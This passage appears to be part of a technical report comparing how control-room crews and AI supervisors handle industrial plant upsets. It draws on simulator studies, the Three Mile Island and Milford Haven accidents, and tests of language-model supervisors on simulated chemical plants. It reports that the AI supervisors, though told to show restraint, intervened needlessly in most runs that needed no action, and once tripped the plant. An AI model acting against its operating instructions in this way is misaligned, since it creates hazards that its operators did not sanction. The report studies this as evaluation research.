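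In many of the other failures, crews also acted too late. All seven crews that let the steam generators boil dry started bleed and feed within the next 25 minutes, early enough to prevent damage to the reactor core. Liao and colleagues point out that the study's criteria were often stricter than those of an ordinary risk assessment, and that a number of crews that failed a task by these criteria later completed it and controlled the event.

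The crews were slow to recognize that the gauges were stuck because they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply and did not stop to think about the levels, even though the trends were on display. According to the NRC, lack of time was not the main problem. A simple mass balance would have exposed the fault, because the level in a boiling vessel cannot hold steady when no water is coming in. People are supposed to contribute this kind of knowledge-based reasoning when the rules don't cover an event. Most crews identified the fault, but only after the deadline.

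A smaller United States study of four crews had more mixed results. In one scenario, a pump appeared to be sending full flow to the steam generators, but a valve that the crews couldn't see from the control room was diverting all of it. All four crews started bleed and feed within the 45 minutes allowed. Falling water levels contradicted the false flow reading, and the crews had more time than the Halden crews had for the relief valve. A tube then broke in the first generator they refilled, where the incoming water could hide the leak. Three of the four crews failed to isolate that generator and control the pressure in time.

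In another scenario, an electrical panel failed and set off a large number of alarms. While the crew dealt with these, the reactor's main pumps lost the cooling for their seals. Each crew had to stop the pumps within a minute of recognising this and start another pump before the seals overheated, but all four crews failed.

### How much crews differ

In the NRC's study, Liao and colleagues found that crews with the same training and procedures handled the same event quite differently. They took different routes through the procedures, worked at different speeds, and divided the work and shared information in different ways. An early choice could change the state of the plant, and with it the readings the crew saw next, so small differences grew. Good emergency procedures therefore don't always make crews behave alike, though analysts often assume they will.

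Some operators followed the procedures to the letter even when this worked against an obvious goal, for example by waiting for conditions to worsen until they matched the written text. Liao and colleagues suggest that people do this under stress to reduce how much they have to think. Others used their own knowledge to tell expected behaviour from unexpected, and acted outside the procedure when it gave too little guidance. Operators misread or skipped steps often enough to note, but their mistakes in assessing the situation seemed to have worse consequences.

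A plant that relies on its operators therefore depends on whichever crew is on shift. If half of all crews would isolate the leak in time, the safeguard may be good on some nights and poor on others, rather than half-effective every night, and managers may not know which nights are which.

### Limits of the simulator evidence

There are too few crews to measure how often rare errors occur. Even if all fourteen crews in a group succeed, the true chance of failure could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.19)¹⁴ is about 0.05. Confirming HEART's figure of 0.003 with the same confidence would take about a thousand runs without a failure. The evidence is much stronger for the hardest tasks, because seven failures in seven attempts are very unlikely unless crews usually fail.

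The analysts did worst on those tasks. Their predictions for the same task typically differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, and they tended to underestimate the chance of failure where the crews struggled most. No method was consistently cautious. A risk assessment could therefore be about right for a routine emergency but underestimate the chance of operator failure in a confusing one.

The scenarios were also unusually hard. Liao and colleagues caution that some contained far more difficulties than standard risk studies assume, and that such combinations are rare in real plants. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, unlike operators on a quiet night shift. Someone also has to think of a fault before it can be simulated, so the study could test events that were new to the crew but not events that nobody had foreseen.

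### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped within seconds. All of this was normal, but the valve then stuck open when it should have closed, and a light on the panel suggested that it had shut.

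The presidential commission, chaired by John Kemeny, explained in its 1979 report why the crew did not realise they were losing water. The reactor had no gauge for the water level in the vessel that held the fuel, so operators judged the amount of water from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally has a cushion of steam at the top. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, raising its level while the reactor was emptying.

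The operators' training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So when emergency pumps started automatically and the level kept rising, the operators cut the flow back within minutes. In Rasmussen's terms, this was a rule-based error. Their rule for a high level was sensible in the events they had practised, but they applied it to an event that only looked similar.

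Other evidence pointed to the leak. The pressure was low, which did not fit with too much water, and the pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot. But the valve had leaked slightly for some time before the accident, so the operators were used to a high temperature there. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Eight minutes into the event, the crew also found that closed valves were blocking the backup supply to the steam generators, which gave them another problem and another possible explanation for what they saw.

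The leak continued for two hours and twenty-two minutes, until the crew shut a backup valve at the suggestion of a shift supervisor who had arrived after the accident began. By then the core was uncovered, and the crew still did not understand how much water they had lost.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disrupted several units. Operators shut most of them down but kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

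The cause was again a valve whose true position differed from the one on the screen. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that the outlet valve of a distillation column was shut when the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and could leave only through the relief valves to the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. A drum on the way to the flare filled with liquid it was not meant to hold, and its outlet pipe broke.

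The operators had hours to find the blockage, far longer than the Halden crews had. Comparing the flow into the column with the flow out would have revealed it. But the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process, so an operator would have had to piece that comparison together from separate screens. Alarms also kept coming, and in the last eleven minutes before the explosion the two operators received 275 of them, about one every five seconds for each person. A common industry definition of an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

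At that rate, nobody can read an alarm, decide what it means and act on it before the next one arrives. Operators start acknowledging alarms just to silence them, and the few that point to the cause, such as the one for the drum, get lost among alarms set off by its effects. An alarm system that works well for a single fault can therefore fail in a large upset, when operators need it most.

HSE also faults the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators could have brought the refinery to a safe state without diagnosing the problem. Instead, they kept trying to solve it, as people often do when stopping is expensive and success seems close.

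### What gets recorded as human error

Accidents are a biased sample of how operators handle unforeseen events, so these two can make operators look worse at it than they are. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that human error plays a part in about 80% of accidents in the process industries and 70% in oil and gas, and notes that the share depends on how each study defines error. These figures don't measure how often operators succeed. Suppose operators face 1,000 upsets and mishandle eight, each of which leads to an accident, while equipment failures cause two more. Human error then accounts for 80% of the accidents, even though the operators coped with more than 99% of the upsets.

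Accident reports leave out near misses like the one at Davis-Besse, a nuclear station in Ohio, in September 1977. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve stuck open there, on a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was rising, but after about twenty minutes they worked out that the valve was open and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, which made the mistake less dangerous, and the event attracted little attention. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to warn other plants not to cut the cooling in this situation, but no such instruction reached the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident.

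Davis-Besse is evidence both for and against operators' ability to handle unfamiliar events. The crew recovered, a success that a list of accidents would leave out. But they initially made the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island, which suggests that the mistake came more from the training and instruments than from the individuals.

Hindsight is another problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more predictable than other people did. An investigator who knows about the stuck valve will see the hot pipe as an obvious clue. The crew saw it as one reading among hundreds and had an ordinary explanation for it. Both problems affect the simulator studies less, because the researchers set the criteria for failure and also counted the successes.

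The best-supported objection is that bad displays and procedures cause much of what investigators call human error. The Halden valve test comes close to proving this, since changing one indicator raised the failure rate from zero to 100%. Most of the causes HSE lists for Milford Haven, such as poor maintenance, an unassessed modification and badly designed graphics, were also outside the operators' control.

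This is a good reason not to blame operators and to spend money on control rooms, but it gives less support to the claim that people handle unforeseen events well. Designers can correct displays for the events they have thought of, but when something unexpected happens, operators will have to work with displays that were not made for it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

### Detection, diagnosis and improvisation

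In unfamiliar events, operators usually detect that something is wrong, because alarms sound or the reactor trips. The crews at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven both knew almost at once that they had an upset. But operators tend to miss a second fault behind the first, like the relief valve at Halden or the pump seals in the American study. They are focused on the problem they already know about, and the instrument that should reveal the other one is wrong or lost among the alarms. These were also trained crews who had reason to expect trouble, and operators who have lost practice may do worse.

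Operators have done worst at diagnosis. When faults were compound or readings misleading, half or more of the crews usually missed the deadline, and at Three Mile Island it took over two hours to close off the leak. More time, a second reading that contradicts the false one, and somebody who has not already settled on an explanation all seem to help. In the American study, crews faced with a false flow reading had both more time and a contradicting reading, and all four coped. At Three Mile Island, the person who had not settled on an explanation was a supervisor who arrived late. Time alone was not enough at Milford Haven, where the operators had five hours but no clear view of the process.

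There is least evidence on how well operators improvise. The simulator crews had to recognise when a known remedy applied, and hardly ever had to invent one. The operators at Three Mile Island were following a rule they had learned, so the accident doesn't show that people improvise badly. The recovery at Fukushima Daini is the best example of successful improvisation, but its staff knew what was broken, had working instruments and had days to act. Operators who understand the problem and have that long may well find a remedy that no procedure lists. If they had a false pressure reading and only twenty minutes before the plant reached the limit, many would probably still be looking for the cause when time ran out.

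## How well AI handles plant upsets

In the simulator studies, licensed crews had the most trouble when misleading readings hid the cause of an upset. Researchers have begun to test AI on similar problems in simulated chemical plants. The AI kept the plants running through most upsets, but ordinary automation sometimes did just as well, and few of the upsets were completely unfamiliar.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model in such designs as a constrained planner. The model proposes a change, and separate software decides whether it may go ahead. The results therefore depend on the checks and the actions engineers make available, as well as the model.

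### An AI supervisor on the Tennessee Eastman plant

The Tennessee Eastman plant that Alhazmi simulated has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the liquid product. The reaction gives off heat, and the plant is unstable without constant control. Because gas keeps returning to the reactor, a disturbance in one vessel spreads to the others, sometimes over many hours. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches 3,000 kilopascals (about thirty times atmospheric pressure) or 175°C, or if any of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

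Alhazmi compared the AI with two levels of conventional automation. Reduced control uses only the basic loops. Full control adds composition trims, which correct the mix of gases entering the reactor, and override loops, which cut production as the pressure nears its limit. Real plants often run without such additions because an analyser is out of service or someone has left a loop in manual. Each AI run began under reduced control, and the AI could turn on the additions.

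The AI made a decision when a new alarm sounded, and otherwise every two hours. Each time, it received a summary of alarms, trends, mass balances and the estimated time left before each limit was reached. It named one of 12 diagnoses and chose one action. It could change one of nine set values, switch on the trims or the overrides, start one of four approved procedures (such as a 25% cut in production), order a shutdown, or do nothing.

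Software checked that each action the AI proposed was permitted and not too large. For changes to set values and loops, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It vetoed an action that would cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or leave too little room below the pressure or temperature limit. These simulations started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance under way, information that would not be available at a real plant. Alhazmi gave the AI this advantage so that nobody could blame its remaining failures on poor estimates of the plant's state.

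Alhazmi tested each configuration on 13 scenarios, each lasting 48 simulated hours. In five of them, the basic loops were enough and the right decision was to leave the plant alone. In another five, reduced control always ended in a high-pressure trip. In the last three, the plant had to switch to another product grade, which reduced control could not do properly. He ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs per configuration. For comparison, he wrote a table of nine alarm-response rules that used the same summary, actions and checks as the AI.

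| Configuration | Trips in 39 runs | Runs with needless action, of 15 | Last diagnosis right, of 39 | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Rule table | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort (main) | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
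| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The AI had three trips in 156 runs, clearly better than reduced control, but full conventional control and the nine rules had none. To prevent the high-pressure trips, the AI mostly had to switch on loops that engineers had already designed and tuned. Full control had those loops on from the start and produced 12% more than the main AI configuration, which kept the pressure slightly lower by feeding the reactor less. This kind of AI supervisor would be most useful at a plant whose advanced loops are often out of service.

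The AI was much better than the rules at working out what was wrong. The main configuration's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 runs, and its last was right in 26. The first figure may slightly understate its ability, because most faults began at two hours, just when the AI could make its first decision, and the readings had not yet changed much. The 22 runs in which it reached a correct diagnosis and kept to it are a better measure. In 11 others it named a correct cause and then abandoned it, though in four of those it returned to a correct one by the end.

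However, a better diagnosis did not mean fewer trips. The rule table almost always got the cause wrong but never tripped the plant, because its standard responses happened to work.

The four AI configurations also acted needlessly in 40 of the 60 runs where they should have left the plant alone. Their instructions were to show restraint, and their summary included an accurate forecast of how the plant would behave over the next six hours if they did nothing. The plant survived the interference in 39 of those runs, but in the other the AI caused a trip that would not otherwise have happened.

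### Five acceptable actions and a trip

In that run, the feed's composition varied randomly. The basic loops would have handled this, and the reactor's pressure was still close to its normal 2,705 kilopascals. Four hours in, GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and began to intervene. By 9.6 hours, it had switched on the overrides, cut production by a quarter, switched on the composition trims, and changed set values for the reactor and its pressure.

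The software had approved all five of these actions. But each one changed the flow of material through the plant, and together they caused a large swing in downstream liquid levels. The stripper slowly drained until, at 16.5 hours, it reached its low-level limit and the plant tripped.

The check missed this for two reasons. It simulated only six hours ahead, so its simulation of GLM-5.2's last action, taken at 9.6 hours, ended at 15.6 hours, about an hour before the trip. It also required a safety margin for pressure and temperature but none for levels, because the vessels are meant to absorb swings. A simulation with a steadily draining stripper would therefore pass as long as the level did not reach its limit within six hours.

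A longer simulation would probably have caught this case, but forecasts for a real plant become less reliable the further ahead they reach. Alhazmi recommends checking sequences of actions together and comparing the vessel levels with what earlier simulations predicted. If the levels diverge from the predictions, control should pass to a fixed safe-parking routine or to an operator.

The other two trips also involved the stripper's level, but a wrong diagnosis led to each. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a change in feed composition for a sticking valve and switched on the trims too late. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a different upset correctly and applied the right remedy, but half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not occurred, and the further changes it made overfilled the stripper. Operators in real accidents have usually made the opposite mistake of sticking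 to a wrong explanation.

These results provide little evidence of how much the check protects the plant. When Alhazmi removed it, the main configuration still completed all 39 runs without a trip. Across the study, the forward simulation blocked only two proposals, both in a run that tripped anyway.

### When the remedy depends on the cause

Alhazmi also tested how much it matters to know the cause of an upset. He generated 64 further scenarios and applied a single fixed response to each, without any AI. The table gives the share of cases in which the plant kept running, for the three kinds of upset where the choice made a difference:

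| Upset | Do nothing | Cut production by 25% | Increase cooling | Composition trims | Override loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feed | 80% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Change in feed composition | 9% | 9% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Compound | 36% | 36% | 36% | 91% | 100% |

Although there were only 10 or 11 cases of each kind, so 9% means one case in 11, the pattern is clear. Cutting production kept the plant running in every feed-loss case, but in almost none where the feed's composition had changed. If the readings fitted both explanations, the composition trims would be a safer guess for an operator or AI than the production cut, because they also kept the plant running in 80% of the feed-loss cases.

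The override loops worked in every case, whatever the cause. They respond to the pressure itself and keep adjusting production as it changes, while the 25% cut is a single fixed reduction. A plant with such a response can survive an ambiguous event without anyone working out its cause, as can a plant with a dependable safe state. Alhazmi found the same when he trained a conventional fault classifier on 48 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 16. Only 52% of its diagnoses were right, but the actions chosen from them prevented every trip because the overrides made up for the mistakes.

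Diagnosis therefore matters most where engineers haven't provided a response that works for all the likely causes. The Tennessee Eastman tests contain few such cases, so they can't show whether the AI's better diagnoses would save a plant when fixed rules would fail.

### Twenty faults on the acetone plant

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios on their simulated acetone plant, each with one to three of ten possible faults. Without an AI, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The researchers then tested four fairly small language models with five ways of screening their proposals. The first allowed any action the plant could carry out. The other four used a second call to the same model, a simulation of the next 30 minutes, a set of fixed rules, or the rules and a simulation together. The rules required the AI to cite trustworthy evidence, name the hazard, act within its authority and follow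 the written procedure, but they did not predict what an action would do.

The number of scenarios that ended in a stop was:

| Model | No screening | Second AI call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With the three more capable models, screened proposals led to five to eight stops, a large improvement on 18. But the same models had seven stops without screening, so most of the improvement came from the models rather than the screening. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

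Screening mattered much more for Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model. When a pump failed, the unscreened model did nothing, even though a standby pump was available. With the rules in force, it started the standby within two and a half minutes. The rules required the model to fill in a structured record and flagged what was missing, which may have led it to the obvious action. A second call to the same model made the results worse.

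Frequent intervention was also risky on this plant. In a separate series, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as it detected a fault. It stopped the plant in nine scenarios without screening, and in five when either the simulation or the rules screened its actions. The researchers had also changed the diagnosis method, so the two series aren't strictly comparable.

In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of the distillation column began to leak. The unscreened AI lowered the drum's target level, so the level controller drew off more product and the drum emptied faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, whereas it would have run for 36 minutes without intervention.

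In the blocked-vent scenario, the unscreened AI kept cutting production and changing the pressure target. This kept the plant running past the point, nearly three hours after the fault began, when it would otherwise have stopped. But the changes also upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the drum ran low about 50 minutes after the simulation cleared the vent. An AI monitoring only the pressure would have missed this remaining danger.

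The hardest scenarios were three with a leaking drum and four in which the condenser lost most of its cooling. For the condenser failures, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated some of the permitted actions one at a time, such as starting a standby pump, changing the feed rate or opening the blowdown valve. None kept the plant within safe limits, although a combination of actions, or one they didn't try, might have worked. If nothing could have saved those four, the best configuration might have avoided only one of its five stops. When a good supervisor can't restore production, it has to recognise this and call for help or shut the plant down in an orderly way.

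### Time to decide

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the AI generated its answers, which makes the results look better than they would in a real control room. After the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column, the plant had about seven minutes before it stopped. In a separate test, detecting this fault took up to two minutes, which could leave only about five for a decision. GPT-5 nano without screening took eight seconds per decision on average, so the pause hardly mattered. Mistral 7B with the simulation took almost seven minutes, so in a real plant its answer would usually have come too late.

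Alhazmi's simulated plant kept running, and each action took effect after a fixed three-minute delay. That delay is reasonable for upsets that develop over hours, as most of his did.

### How new the upsets were

None of these faults was entirely new. Alhazmi used disturbances built into the long-studied Tennessee Eastman simulator, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. Vyas and Mercangöz took their faults from a catalogue that was available to the diagnostic stage. The combinations were newer, since a person or an AI may have encountered three faults separately but never together. The AI often handled combinations that included a failed pump, but starting the standby pump was already on its list of actions.

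The remedies were familiar too. Alhazmi acknowledges that the permitted actions included loops that could rescue his plant from every upset in the main test. The AI had to choose a prepared remedy and apply it at the right time, much as the crews at Halden did. Unlike the staff at Fukushima Daini, it never had to invent one.

Whether the AI noticed a problem also depended on what engineers had chosen to show it. In an early version of Alhazmi's test, the summary listed the target grade and the actual grade separately, which gave the model all the information it needed. Yet in one scenario the main configuration took no action in any of three runs, although the product was 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary stated the difference directly, the same configuration acted every time and the error fell to 0.2 points. Engineers can write clear summaries for the problems they foresee,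 but in a novel event the summary may leave out the crucial quantity because nobody thought to calculate it.

In other respects, the studies may underestimate AI. Neither used the strongest models of late 2026, and the models on the acetone plant were especially small. A newer test of diagnosis alone suggests that model strength matters. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven models to tell normal operation of the Tennessee Eastman plant from five faults. They were right 65% of the time on average, but Claude Opus 5.5 reached 83%, the same as a simple statistical classifier built for the task.

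The classifier had learned from 50 examples of each condition, whereas the language models received only short descriptions and a reference for normal operation. A novel event has no examples to learn from, so the language models may be more useful than the classifier in that case, despite their lower scores. But Kim's test required the models to pick one of six answers, so it could not show what they would do when none fitted.

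Kim also gave the models the classifier's answer to see whether they could combine it with their own diagnosis. Their average accuracy rose to 77%, still below that of the classifier alone. When the classifier was right and a model had been wrong, the model stayed wrong almost half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 used none of the 15 corrections available to it. Adding a capable AI model to supervise a good diagnostic tool therefore won't necessarily give better results than the tool alone.

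A well-understood upset can also take conventional automation outside the conditions it was tuned for. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, studied this on a simulated distillation column. The conventional controller relied on a simplified model that was accurate only near a given operating point, and an AI chose new purity targets for it every five minutes. When the column had to reach a new target far from its usual conditions, the AI cut the accumulated error to roughly a third or less of the error with the controller alone. When the column only had to hold steady against a disturbance, the AI made the error about ten times larger. These results fit Alhazmi's finding that AI tends to interfere when simple loops can handle an upset, and they suggest that AI is most useful when the plant needs a new plan.

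This evidence doesn't show whether AI handles upsets better than operators do. Neither Alhazmi nor Vyas and Mercangöz tested any people. The simulator crews often failed when readings misled them, but they faced different emergencies, had minutes to act, and had no exact forecast of how the plant would behave. A fair comparison would give a crew and an AI the same plant, information and time to respond.

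### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

An AI that can't diagnose a novel event could still be useful if it recognised that the event was unfamiliar. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes several versions of the usual way to do this, which is to compare the plant with its normal operation. The simplest flags any sensor reading more than three standard deviations from its average. Another predicts each sensor's reading from all the others and raises an alarm when the predictions are wrong. This can expose a false reading that looks normal by itself.

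The detector on the acetone plant works on a similar principle, and it confirmed the false pressure reading within one minute. The main sign was that the pressure no longer fitted the other measurements, and the detector correctly singled out the pressure signal. An early warning could be very valuable in this event because an operator would see an ordinary-looking number on the screen. The blocked vent took eight and a half minutes to confirm because it developed gradually.

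Naming the fault was harder. At the moment of detection, a simple rule-based method ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and the somewhat larger GPT-5 mini in 18. The methods confused vent blockages with false pressure readings, for example, because their early symptoms are similar. All three methods had a true fault among their top three guesses every time, but the catalogue included every true fault.

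For a fault outside the catalogue, the AI needs to be able to answer "none of these". Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, trained a system to do this on the Tennessee Eastman plant. Their neural network turns a stretch of readings into a point, and examples of the same condition form clusters of points. A condition can have several clusters, because the same fault looks different when the plant is making a different product. The system then measures how far a new point lies from the nearest cluster of the condition it most resembles:

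distance = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r is the new point, μ is the centre of the cluster and Σ describes how its points spread. With a single measurement, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the distance is improbably large compared with the distances of known examples, the system labels the event unknown.

The researchers withheld some faults from training and tested the system on them. On average, six standard methods mistook the withheld faults for familiar conditions more than half the time. The new system did so in 1.3% of cases. It also worked on a small physical test rig with a blocked pump or pipe, although one of the older methods did almost as well there.

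The accuracy of the standard methods depended heavily on which fault was withheld. When it was the loss of a feed, all of them were more than 90% accurate overall. When it was one of the subtler faults, their accuracy fell below 60% in about half the comparisons. The methods can therefore flag an unfamiliar event fairly easily if it looks dramatic, but they tend to mistake one that resembles a known condition for that condition, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

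Li and colleagues took the withheld faults from the simulator's standard list, so they knew roughly what "unknown" would look like when they designed the test. An unforeseen fault in a real plant could be stranger and easier to spot, or it could affect something that no sensor measures. The system also wrongly called 1.1% of familiar samples unknown. If that rate held in normal running, with one judgement every three minutes, it would raise about five false alarms a day. Engineers could reduce the number by waiting for several warnings in a row, but the response would be slower.

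### Handing the plant back

Once an AI recognises that it may be unable to handle an upset, it can bring the plant to a safe state or call the operator. A cautious AI will call often. In a small pilot using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four of his 13 scenarios, Alhazmi measured coverage, the share of the running time that the AI managed without handing control to an operator. He varied whether the forward simulation included the disturbance, as it did in the main tests, and whether a stricter gate limited when the AI could act.

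| | Simulation knows the disturbance | Simulation does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stricter gate | 1.00 | 0.845 |
| With the stricter gate | 0.408 | 0.395 |

The gate made far more difference than forecast quality. At a coverage of 0.408, the AI would manage about 20 hours of a 48-hour run and the operator the other 28. With only four scenarios and one model, the exact figures mean little. Alhazmi also doesn't report how many needless or harmful actions the gate prevented, so the pilot doesn't show whether the gate's caution was worth the reduction in AI coverage.

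A strict safety check can also block good decisions because of how engineers set it up. In Rosenthal's tests, 534 of the check's 590 interventions happened when the required purity was exactly at a safety limit, so the smallest deviation counted as a violation. Setting the required purity slightly inside the limit might have avoided many of these interventions without making the column less safe.

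Alhazmi proposes judging any such gate by both risk and coverage, the share of upsets the AI handles itself, since an AI can avoid every mistake by handing everything to the operator. High coverage brings back Bainbridge's problem, because the operator would receive only the strangest upsets. An AI that could better detect its own limits would time those handovers better, but the operator would still have to resolve the upsets that the AI could not.

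## Whether operator and AI together beat either alone

Operators tend to struggle when readings mislead them, and AI sometimes intervenes when it should leave a plant alone. Because these weaknesses differ, each might correct the other's mistakes, which is the hope behind intelligence augmentation. But together they will outperform the better of the two only if the operator can tell, often enough, which of them is right.

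### How a pair can do worse than its better member

Suppose a plant has 100 upsets. Left alone, the AI would choose the wrong response in 10 of them and the operator in 20. How much the two can help each other depends on whether they go wrong in the same upsets:

| Upsets in which | Errors independent | Operator shares all the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the AI is wrong | 8 | 0 |
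| Only the operator is wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 2 | 10 |

Suppose that in 100 upsets the operator alone would fail in 20 and the AI alone in 10. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong in only 2, so a pair that always chose the right answer when they disagreed would fail only twice. In a real control room, the operator has to decide whether to take the AI's advice. Suppose the operator accepts good advice in 12 of the 18 upsets where only the AI is right, and rejects bad advice in 4 of the 8 where only the operator is right. The pair then fails in 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 upsets, which is fewer than the operator alone but more than the AI alone.

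If the operator shares all the AI's errors, the operator's check adds nothing, and even a perfect referee would leave 10 failures in 100 upsets. This can happen when both depend on the same information, such as the false pressure reading on the acetone reactor. A risk assessment that treated their errors as independent would multiply 10% by 20% and expect two failures rather than 10.

A better AI also leaves the operator less to contribute. If the AI is wrong once in 100 upsets, an operator who wrongly overrides it twice adds more errors than they could prevent by catching its one mistake. A plant might still accept the extra errors if the two overrides reduced production somewhat and the AI's mistake would have burst a vessel.

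### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students doing a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was usually correct. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it did not report, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

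People can also trust automation too little. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to doubt it later, even when it was right. Hospital staff who see too many warnings start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Similarly, Kim found that language models kept their wrong diagnoses after seeing a classifier's correct ones.

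Telling operators to trust the AI less would prevent some errors and cause others. They need to trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong, which requires some evidence to tell which is the case.

### Evidence from other fields

The broadest evidence on such pairs comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared each pair with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Apart from a small correction, their measure was:

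g = (pair's average score − better member's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The average effect was g = −0.23, so the human-AI pairs did somewhat worse than the better of the two working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average pair would rank at about the 41st percentile among those better members. But the pairs clearly outperformed people working alone (g = 0.64). A company that compared its operators with and without AI could therefore see a large improvement and not discover that the AI would have done better by itself.

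Despite this average, adding the AI tended to help where people were better than it to begin with. Adding a person tended to make the results worse where the AI was better, as expected from the arithmetic above. Pairs also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. Handling an upset mostly means making decisions, so operators would probably add most in events they understand better than the AI does. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and there are probably fewer such events in 2026 because AI is stronger.

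More recent work questions how well short experiments predict what happens in long use. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of help from algorithms, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change how they decide as they get used to the algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

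The immediate effect is the difference the AI makes the first time an operator uses it. The habituation effect is the further difference between a regular user and a first-time user. For example, an AI might at first raise the share of upsets that operators handle well by 10 percentage points. After a year, the operators might have stopped checking its advice, and their share might be 12 points lower than that of first-time users. The total effect would then be −2 points, although a one-afternoon trial would have shown +10.

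### An AI adviser in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiments for process plants come from a group in Turin and Dublin, which simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of operator support. The first group had an unsorted alarm list and procedures on paper. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. Each group had 23 members, and the analysis covers 87 of the 92 participants.

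The adviser tested in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) combined two kinds of AI. A probabilistic model built from the plant's physical equations detected the fault and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. If a step required an exact setting, a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, proposed one. The adviser displayed that setting only if it fell within the first model's acceptable range, and otherwise displayed just the range. The AI could warn of a fault before any alarm sounded, but the participant had to carry out every action.

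Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. A pump kept drawing methanol out while too little nitrogen came in to replace it, so the pressure fell. Air could eventually have entered the tank and formed a flammable mixture. The participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The third was a cooling fault that nobody could fix from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent a worker to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms.

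The third and fourth groups differed only in the AI, so comparing them shows what it added:

| Did adding the AI bring a statistically significant improvement? | Tank pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster first action | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fewer alarms | Yes | Yes | No |
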